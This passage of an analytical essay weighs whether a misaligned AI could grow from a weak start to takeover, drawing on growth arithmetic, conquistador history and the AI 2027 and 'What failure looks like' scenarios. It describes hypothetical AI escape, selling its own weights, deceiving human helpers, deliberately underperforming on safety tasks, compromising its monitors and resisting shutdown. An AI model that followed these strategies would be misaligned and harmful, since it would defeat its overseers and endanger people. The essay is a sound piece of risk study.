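| Threefold every year | 3% a year | 13 years | 2.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 3% a year | 21 years | 3.5 years |

Companies that grow this fast have investors, staff and the right to sign contracts. A fugitive AI would lack all of these, although it could steal.

The formula helps the defender of takeover scenarios less than it first seems to, because losses may recur. An AI that doubles every month but loses 90% every four months grows only 1.6-fold in each four-month period, so it needs almost ten years to catch up instead of 20 months. If the losses come every three months, it shrinks. An actor that loses everything cannot recover at any growth rate. Growth protects against partial losses, and copying makes partial losses more common than total ones, so growth and copying work best together.

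Steady exponential growth is also a strong assumption. A millionfold increase would take Sable from 2,000 GPUs to two billion, far more than industry has ever made for data centres. An AI could double its share of existing chips several times by renting or stealing them, but eventually it would have to wait for factories to make more.

### Alice and Alpha

An escaped model may not start poor, because the model itself is valuable property. In a thought experiment that alignment researchers have discussed, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha seems to have between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, and under the catch-up formula Alice would take a long time to catch up.

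The argument compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The fund has 10,000 times as much money. If the employee's capital grew by 10% a year and the fund's by 5%, the employee would take almost 200 years to catch up. But much of a hedge fund's value lies in its trading strategies, and an employee who knows them has taken perhaps a tenth of the fund's value rather than a ten-thousandth. Similarly, much of Alpha's value lies in Alice's weights, which Alice now also has.

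Alice could sell them to Alpha's competitor, Beta. If a monopoly on Alice's services is worth one to three times the training cost, competition halves the profits, and Beta expects between 10% and 50% of the market, then multiplying these figures gives a price between $50 billion and $750 billion. In the original version of the argument, the upper end was $1.5 trillion.

This price is probably too high. Two sellers can undercut each other until profits fall by much more than half, especially when they sell software, which costs little to copy. Courts could stop Beta from using stolen weights, and customers might distrust a rogue AI. Alice also has trouble enforcing the bargain, because Beta can't fully inspect the goods without receiving them. Once it has them, it could run its own copy of Alice under guard and refuse to pay the one outside.

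Other readers objected that the argument concedes too much by assuming that resources decide the contest. Alice might steal money, sabotage Alpha or turn Alpha's own copy against it, and a large company can lose valuable assets without being outspent. These readers are right that a ratio of resources doesn't predict every outcome, but sabotage can fail, and each attempt risks exposing Alice.

Even at the full price, the sale would shorten the path by less than one might expect. Becoming a hundred times richer saves an actor 6.6 doublings, which is about seven months if its wealth doubles monthly and nearly seven years if it doubles yearly. The sale would matter more for survival, because $50 billion would cover many ordinary setbacks. But Alice must complete the deal while it is still weak, and Beta would then know about it.

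### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

The catch-up formula works only if g stays above w. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this condition on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one AI project, perhaps a small one, could go from modest ability to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought the rest of the world would grow along with it.

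They agreed that growth could be very fast. Hanson estimated from the history of the human economy that it doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years or so under industry. Another similar transition would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But farming and industry had spread far beyond the people who began them, because others could trade, copy and specialise. Hanson expected AI developers to do the same, buying tools and knowledge from one another instead of building everything alone.

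Yudkowsky disagreed mainly because an AI could use its intelligence to improve its own intelligence, which no earlier firm or country could do directly. He also argued that small changes in a mind can have very large effects, since human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in design, yet humans gained enormous power over the world. Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to language and culture, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries, so he read the same history as evidence that sharing is important.

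In the formula, Yudkowsky expected w to stay near the old human rate while g rose, and Hanson expected the two to rise together. A project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources and doubles every month needs 20 months to catch up with a static world. If the world grows nine-tenths as fast as the project, catching up takes over sixteen years.

Developments since 2008 give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading models came from several large companies that spend enormous sums on computers and have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would have expected. Yet one general method of training has produced ability in many fields at once, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than one in which specialised tools slowly accumulate.

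A project might not need to outgrow everyone if, as in Kokotajlo's model, it can keep some of its discoveries secret. He argued that secrets can last long enough, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. AI companies can also fund themselves with investors' money for years, so they don't have to reveal their best work by selling it.

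Kokotajlo imagined a leading project whose advantage narrows from a year to six months. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years of progress at the old speed. He gave the range as 15 to 150 years, which would require a lead of a year and a half. He thought a thirty-year advantage would be sufficient, but a six-month lead provides that only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. His case is therefore stronger for a lead of a year or more.

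### The pace of AI-assisted research in 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

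Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports seeing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

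Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could accelerate other developers. The redaction is a real example of the secrecy in Kokotajlo's model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. If computing power and better methods contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving methods requires labour and computers for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these two equal weight, research output rises with the square root of each, so with the same computers, doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Because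 new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra suggests that the labour multiplier is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-driven progress, based on what it expected from future models.

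Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some components of research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be valuable at many stages without speeding up the whole process if the slowest stage still depends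 on people or experiments.

If both companies' accounts of their own progress are right, one leading developer is accelerating while another is not, and the gap between them could widen as Yudkowsky predicted. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would gain a year's worth of progress each year on a rival still at the old pace. But this is uncertain, because the estimate based on all developers' models is lower and the two companies measured their progress in different ways.

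None of this research took place on a few hidden servers. In Cotra's simple model, a group with a hundred times the usual labour but a hundredth of the usual computing power makes progress at only the usual rate, because √(100 × 0.01) = 1. An escaped AI would do worse, since its labour also runs on chips. With 1% of the computers, it could run about 1% of the copies, and its research would go about 1% as fast. The evidence from 2026 supports rapid growth by an AI inside a well-equipped company much better than by an escaped one.

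### Labour, chips and legal standing

An AI that can copy itself gets skilled labour for the price of the computers that run the copies. Copying also protects it against deletion. Human conspirators can match neither advantage, because a thousand people with the same goals take a generation to raise and none of them can be restored from a backup. These large advantages make the ordinary accidents that befall Clausewitz's traveller much less dangerous to an AI.

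But copies share weaknesses as well as skills. If one misjudges how a bank will respond to a suspicious payment, the others are likely to misjudge it too. If investigators find a way to recognise one copy, they may be able to recognise them all. An AI could reduce this risk by training varied versions of itself, but they would be harder to coordinate or trust.

Chips are the most immediate limit. Once every available GPU is busy, a new copy only slows the others down. Electricity is another limit. A base of 2,000 GPUs draws roughly two or three megawatts, about as much as 2,000 American homes, and whoever sells the AI that power may wonder what it is for. Building new chip factories takes even longer. A modern plant costs billions of dollars and depends on specialised suppliers in several countries, and a million more AI engineers could design another plant but could not physically build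 it.

An AI also has no legal standing. It can't own a building or ask a court to return stolen money. Karnofsky answered that human allies could sign the contracts, or that an AI could impersonate a customer online. Either might work for a while, but an ally who holds the lease can keep the property, and an impersonator can lose its accounts when a company checks its identity.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all these limits, because they expect the AI to use human infrastructure until it has a replacement. During that period it may have a wide margin against small accidents but a thin one against a general shutdown. People could cut the power to every copy they knew about, if they agreed that the danger justified losing the services those computers provided.

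## The view that margins can be borrowed from divided opponents

A small force doesn't need enough soldiers, food and shelter of its own if other people will provide them. Kokotajlo's counterexamples to the China argument are three conquerors who relied on such help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532. From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans.

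Kokotajlo credits the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors' success partly to better technology and partly to diplomatic and strategic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. The Spanish and Portuguese had spent decades conquering islands and coasts, and their opponents had never dealt with such invaders.

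In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The attacker defeats rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. Suppose an army can beat opponents twice its size and recruits half of those it defeats. If its losses are small, it doubles with each victory, so an army of 500 reaches 128,000 after eight. More generally, an army that can beat opponents k times its size and recruits a fraction r of them grows by a factor of 1 + kr with each victory.

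An army that fights its opponents one at a time never has to be stronger than all of them together. But it needs a series of opponents of suitable size who don't combine, and it has to keep winning. If it has a 90% chance of winning each battle, it has only a 43% chance of winning eight in a row.

### Cortés from the landing to the siege

The numbers for the Mexican war are rough. Most come from Spaniards who hoped for rewards from the crown and had reasons to exaggerate the enemy's strength. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, they also had reasons to understate how many native soldiers fought beside them.

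Kendall Hunt's *The Conquest of Mexico* puts the force that left Cuba in February 1519 at 550 soldiers, about 200 Cuban Indians and 16 horses. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, and probably faced execution if he went back. On the Mexican coast he allied with the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. He then scuttled his ships so that his men couldn't desert, which also left them no way to retreat.

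According to HistoryNet's account of the campaign's first battles, Cortés marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters. In early September he reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had almost surrounded. Its army attacked him repeatedly, by day and by night. Within days, about 50 of the Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. Judging by what the porters could carry, the expedition had brought enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. In *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcaltec general of that name, the historian Ross Hassig considers Cortés's defeat inevitable by then.

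Instead the Tlaxcaltecs stopped fighting. Their general, Xicotencatl, wanted to continue, but the ruling council sided with a rival king, Maxixcatl, who favoured peace. Xicotencatl ignored the council's order until other contingents withdrew and left him too few men to be sure of winning. Hassig attributes the council's decision to this rivalry, to heavy losses and to the military value of the Spaniards. Mexican armies tried to win by breaking the enemy's line, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could open a gap, and Tlaxcala had the thousands of soldiers needed to exploit it. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), puts more weight on fear. Cortés had burned more than ten villages, and the Tlaxcaltecs could not protect the rest.

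In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of some 200,000 people. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage within about a week and ruled through him for more than five months. Townsend thinks the arrest probably happened only in April 1520. The Spaniards depended on the city for food, and Cortés sent nobody word of the capture he later claimed, though he had men who could build ships. If Townsend is right, the Spaniards spent most of this period as guests, and the case is weaker evidence that a few hundred people can control an empire by holding its ruler.

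In April 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with troops Velázquez had sent to arrest Cortés. Brewminate's *Spanish Conquistadors and the Fall of Aztec Tenochtitlan* reports that Narváez had more than 800 soldiers, while Cortés could bring only about 300 from the capital. Cortés surprised Narváez's troops at their camp and took the survivors into his own army.

While Cortés was away, his men in Tenochtitlan massacred warriors at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out along the causeways on the night of 30 June, after Moctezuma had died. By Hassig's count, Cortés had now lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcaltecs. Tlaxcala's leaders sheltered the survivors, although Xicotencatl argued against it, but they demanded a larger share of the future gains, including lordship over three cities.

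In the following months Cortés attacked Aztec allies and won over a faction of the ruling family in Tetzcoco, a major city across the lake from the capital. Tlaxcaltec labourers cut the timber for thirteen small warships, and more Spaniards arrived by sea. Townsend quotes Cortés's count of his troops on 28 April 1521, which gives 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. The Spaniards made up at most 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. On 30 June the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards and many of Cortés's allies went home, but the siege continued and the city surrendered on 13 August.

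| Stage | Cortés's margin | Who supplied it | What could have ended the expedition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 1519 | Ships for a retreat, until he scuttled them | Backers in Cuba | Arrest or mutiny |
| War with Tlaxcala | A few hours' ammunition | The expedition itself | Another week of attacks |
| Stay in Tenochtitlan | Food and shelter, later a hostage | The Aztecs | A decision to starve or attack the guests |
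| Narváez's landing | Surprise | His own men | One lost battle |
| Flight, 1520 | A refuge | Tlaxcala | Tlaxcala's refusal |
| Siege, 1521 | Soldiers, food, labour and fresh Spaniards | Several cities, and ships from overseas | Most allies leaving for good |

Even after forming an alliance, Cortés had a thin safety margin for well over a year, and one decision by somebody else could have destroyed him. His position became safer only when he had several allies. The support of Tetzcoco made him less dependent on Tlaxcala, and shortly before the siege he had the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl hanged, which he could hardly have risked a year earlier. The official reason was desertion, but Hassig suspects that Cortés wanted to remove a political opponent.

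The events of 30 June also show a weakness of borrowed margins. Hassig describes support that rose and fell with the course of battle as common in the region's warfare. An ally who leaves after a defeat takes away spare strength when the borrower needs it most. This corresponds to backups in the ten-step plan failing together with the original.

### Plassey and the revenue of Bengal

The English East India Company went further by turning a borrowed margin into one of its own. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it early the next year, then conspired with leading bankers and Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, to replace the nawab. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, and faced roughly 50,000.

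Mir Jafar's division, a large part of the nawab's army, stood aside, and a rainstorm soaked much of the nawab's gunpowder. Fewer than thirty of Clive's men died. But his safety margin had depended on Mir Jafar, whose messages were so ambiguous that, two days before the battle, Clive had voted with most of his officers to delay the attack. If Mir Jafar had fought for the nawab, the Company's army might well have been lost.

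Mir Jafar became nawab and in return paid about £2.5 million to the Company and £234,000 to Clive. In 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who later went to war with it and lost. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Indian taxpayers now financed the soldiers who kept the Company in power. Its armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian.

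A regular income is a much better margin than an ally's goodwill, because paid soldiers usually stay after a defeat. In 1780 the army of Mysore destroyed an East India Company force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur, more men than Clive's whole army at Plassey, yet the Company continued the war.

After Kokotajlo's talk, a reader asked whether holding conquered territory costs more than it yields. Kokotajlo answered that many conquerors had quickly turned the people they conquered into additional military force. The Bengal case supports his answer, though the Company needed eight years and a second war to secure the revenue. The Company also overspent, and in 1773 it had to accept a government loan, and Parliament gained more control over its affairs.

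### Disease, weapons and help from home

Many historians think epidemics contributed greatly to the Spanish victories. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* goes further, saying that disease left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. If so, Cortés's victory would be an example of a small force defeating a society that was already collapsing.

The order of events counts against the strong version, because smallpox came with Narváez's expedition in 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and entered the capital. It also struck both sides. Hassig notes that it killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitlahuac, and Maxixcatl, the Spaniards' strongest supporter in Tlaxcala. But most Spaniards had probably survived smallpox in childhood, so the epidemic made them more important relative to everyone else.

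Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories. He had also argued that even if disease had removed 90% of an empire's strength, a few hundred invaders would still have overcome enormous odds. Critics replied that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and therefore far more than 90% of its power. This argument doesn't fit Tenochtitlan very well, since the Aztecs chose another emperor and held out for over two months. It fits Peru better, where an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's third case avoids the problem, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in Afonso's conquests.

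Weapons are harder to discount. Townsend thinks European technology, including ships and horses, made it inevitable that Cortés or some later expedition would defeat the Aztecs. After fleeing the capital, Cortés's men fought for several weeks before he recorded a Spanish death in the new campaign. Kokotajlo calls the advantage real but far from overwhelming. Many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the local quilted cotton, and the expedition was nearly destroyed more than once.

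Townsend and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems. Townsend accepts that greater numbers or hunger would have defeated the Spaniards without native help, but argues that Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. On that account, weapons and diplomacy are parts of one explanation, because the weapons made an alliance with Cortés worth having. Likewise, an AI could borrow a margin only from people who wanted something it could provide.

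Kokotajlo also describes the conquests as more or less completed without support from home. This understates the support that arrived by sea. According to HistoryNet, later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, though only about half survived. Townsend adds that native leaders understood the value of the Spaniards' connections overseas. Clive had help from a royal regiment and a naval squadron. An AI that escaped from its developer would have no comparable outside support, although one working secretly within a large company or an army might.

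### The expeditions that failed

Studying only successful conquerors makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that three such victories from one small region within a few decades can hardly be coincidence. He had predicted a third case from the first two, and then found Afonso. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were few comparable empires that the Spaniards could have failed to conquer. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died, mostly of hunger.

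Expeditions also failed in other ways. In 1517, two years before Cortés sailed, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition to Yucatán. Narváez led some 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews a history of Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to take the northern Inca lands in 1534. Alvarado, formerly one of Cortés's captains, lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes, then found that rival Spaniards had arrived first. The New York Review of Books describes a settlement in Virginia in 1570 whose interpreter, Paquiquineo, had lived among the Spaniards for years. After the ships left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans.

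Afonso's record is also more mixed than Kokotajlo suggests when he writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. Early in 1510 the Portuguese attacked Calicut and had to retreat with heavy losses. Afonso took Goa soon afterwards, lost it within months and recaptured it in November. In 1513 he failed at Aden, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. He could survive these defeats because he still had a fleet to withdraw in.

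Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region, and one genuine success is enough to establish that, however many others fail. The failures do matter to the practical reading of the bootstrapping objection, which is about how often a weak actor survives. If an expedition must get through five crises with even odds in each, its chance of success is about 3%. People remember the expeditions that succeed, and among thirty like this one there is still a 61% chance of at least one success.

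The true odds were probably better than 3%, since both great empires fell within about fifteen years. But two cases are too few to estimate the odds well. Matthew Restall considers Cortés a mediocre captain and incredibly lucky, according to HistoryNet's review of his book on Cortés.

### Who used whom

Recent historians object to how the question is usually put. Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* treats the war mainly as a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. Federico Navarrete, writing in Noticonquista (2021), a Mexican university's history project, describes the besieging force as many armies, each with its own command and goals. He finds it impossible to believe that Cortés gave orders to the rulers of Tlaxcala or Tetzcoco, whose peoples were much richer and more powerful than his contingent. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets even the phrase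 "native allies", because the local leaders were often the ones who formed the alliance.

In 1519 it was largely true that the Tlaxcaltecs were using Cortés. Tlaxcala was the stronger partner, could have ended the expedition, and wanted the Aztecs beaten. But his story may still show something about what a small force can do, because the Spaniards eventually ruled the whole region, including Tlaxcala.

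The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), attributes part of this reversal to different expectations. A dominant city in central Mexico normally taxed the cities it defeated but left their rulers and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect Spain's much more direct control. They did better than most, and for the rest of the century they argued for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic".

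Other allies turned against the Spanish when they saw the rule they had helped to establish. The Kaqchikel Maya joined Alvarado's conquest of Guatemala in 1524, soon rebelled, and rose again in the 1530s. In Peru, Pizarro's party ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

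These revolts came too late. New settlers kept arriving, while epidemics reduced the native population and old rivalries kept former allies apart. Tlaxcala could easily have destroyed Cortés in 1519 or 1520, but not ten years later. A borrower who gains strength from a source the lenders don't control will eventually stop needing them, and the lenders may not notice when that happens.

### Human allies of an AI

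Kokotajlo suggests that a conflict over AI might set humans against humans with AI advisers. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down the rebellions of others. For this to happen, people need only be as divided as they usually are. The Tlaxcaltecs were perhaps no more than two decades from defeat by the Aztecs, so they had little to lose by accepting a dangerous partner. A government losing a war or a company about to go bankrupt could reason the same way.

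Unlike the Tlaxcaltecs, people today have read about Cortés, but the historical evidence on how much that would help is mixed. Indian rulers after 1757 knew what had happened in Bengal, but in 1798 the ruler of Hyderabad still agreed to host and pay for Company troops, because he feared his neighbours more. Japan's leaders, by contrast, studied China's defeat in the Opium War of 1839–42 and later modernised their country without falling under foreign rule. A warning is most useful to people who have time to prepare and face no immediate threat.

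An AI's allies would also have options that Tlaxcala lacked. The Tlaxcaltecs couldn't copy their Spanish allies, but a human partner who obtained an AI's weights could keep a guarded copy as a tool, as Beta might do with Alice. The partner could also report the AI to the authorities in exchange for protection. Both risks are greatest while the AI is weak, when it has few other partners and no way to punish a betrayal.

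The AI could reduce these risks by concealing who it is. The Tlaxcaltecs knew that Cortés was a foreigner with plans of his own, and they bargained with that in mind. Someone who believes they are working online for an ordinary client has no reason to bargain that way or keep watch. An AI could also recruit many such helpers at once, so it would not depend on any one of them as Cortés depended on the Tlaxcaltecs in 1519. But people it has deceived have not agreed to support a takeover. They can rent servers or deliver packages, but they may desert when a task looks seriously dangerous. One who becomes suspicious could also lead investigators to the rest.

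A rogue AI would also face more competition than the Spanish did in 1519, when nobody else in Mexico could offer Tlaxcala guns and cavalry. A government or company that wants help from an AI can buy it legally from several developers, whose systems mostly do as they are told. A rogue AI would have to offer something that those systems refuse to provide or cannot do as well. If its skills were ordinary, its most likely customers would be criminals and hostile states, who would have good reasons to keep its secret and few scruples about seizing the AI.

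## The view that people will hand over the margins

An AI's owner has much less reason to distrust it than a stranger has to distrust an escaped AI that contacts them. Owners want their systems to work, so they supply computers, electricity, money and permission to act, and they supply more when the results are good. A misaligned AI could gain power this way without seizing anything. Sotala gives the simple example of a company that lets an AI run its business and use its resources freely.

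This arrangement also protects the AI from most ordinary friction. The company replaces servers that fail, and its shareholders bear the loss when a project goes badly. Someone else pays for the backups in the ten-step plan. The AI's main danger is that the owner will stop paying, since that one decision could remove every backup at once.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a handover is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues. In one of its two endings, "slowdown", people shut down a misaligned AI in time, and in the other, "race", they keep using it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them.

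The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. Early in 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that if its model Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers and installing copies of itself, though it never tries. By June the company is running 250,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3, on 6% of its computing power, and its algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI.

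Agent-4 arrives in September, and 300,000 copies work at about fifty times human speed. Its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and are roughly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity, because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because as long as it seems obedient, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

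Agent-3, which helps to monitor the newer Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. But the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

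Agent-4's margin is thinnest at this vote. If two members had changed sides, it would probably have lost its computers and its chance to design a successor. Like Cortés in Tlaxcala, it survives because a divided council is more afraid of someone else.

| Date | What the AI controls | Who grants it | Can people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Much of OpenBrain's research, and its cybersecurity | OpenBrain | Yes |
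| November 2027 | More freedom in product development, lobbying and military research | The Oversight Committee | Yes, but the AI has compromised the monitoring |
| December 2027 | The trust of senior politicians and officers | The officials who consult it | Probably, for the last time |
| Mid-2028 | All of OpenBrain's computers | OpenBrain | On paper |
| Late 2028 | Factories that make a million robots a month, and many weapons | The American and Chinese governments, and investors | Very doubtful, though the AIs still use human labour |
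| 2029 | Both countries' AI infrastructure | Both governments, by treaty | No |
| Early 2030 | Land outside the factory zones | Governments that the AI has captured | No |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could still probably "pull the plug", so it prefers to work through existing institutions. It gives officials excellent advice and arranges favours between them. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. It argues that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe and that they are winning.

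Military rivalry leads people to hand over the most. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones where an AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo explained how the robot economy could start from the ordinary one. A company with a superintelligence would buy or hire car factories and convert them to make robots. It would also pay millions of people, including some with no construction experience, to follow the AI's instructions, sent to their phones.

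In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations, but the AIs design it to serve themselves. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on people, because each further grant from them improves its chance of success. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Sable released its pandemic while it still needed human workers, a risk Consensus-1 can avoid because it has robots that can do their jobs.

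The number of robots depends heavily on how fast the factories multiply. At the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. If output doubled every year, the factories would make only about 32 million more by the middle of 2030, which is less than 1% of the world's human workforce. If it doubled every two months, they would make about 1.5 billion. The scenario's guess is that the zones would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster while they could trade with the human economy. An AI would need only enough robots to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories, not enough to replace every worker, but at the slower rate even that might take longer than the story allows.

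### What the authors have revised

In April 2025 the *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach a general human level, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. By the time of the Rodriguez interview, Kokotajlo's median was 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%.

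The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. METR's findings at Anthropic had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

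All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They want the industry to pause first. In July the group had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

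Apart from these changes to dates, Kokotajlo has conceded a weakness in the plot. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and he now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. He wrote this in a commentary on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant published in January 2026. If he is right, withdrawal is less reliable than the original slowdown ending implied.

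### Control that passes without a decisive move

The handover in *AI 2027* still involves an adversary with a plan. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a handover without one. In the first of its two parts, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, because trial and error works well on them. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. At first people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to make these corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has failed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

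The second part adds AIs that seek influence. Christiano argues that training may produce such systems because an AI that wants influence has reason to perform well in training. Early on, these AIs gain influence by looking harmless and being useful, such as by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Eventually society depends on automation so much that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the AIs have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make some of them fail or defect, which would damage the systems around them and lead others to do the same.

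Christiano's influence-seekers don't need a common plan or a secret base, because each needs only to stay in use until people can no longer manage without such systems. Carl Shulman, another researcher, commented that readers wrongly took this story to exclude robot armies. If every effective army is robotic by then, influence-seeking systems would also control the weapons.

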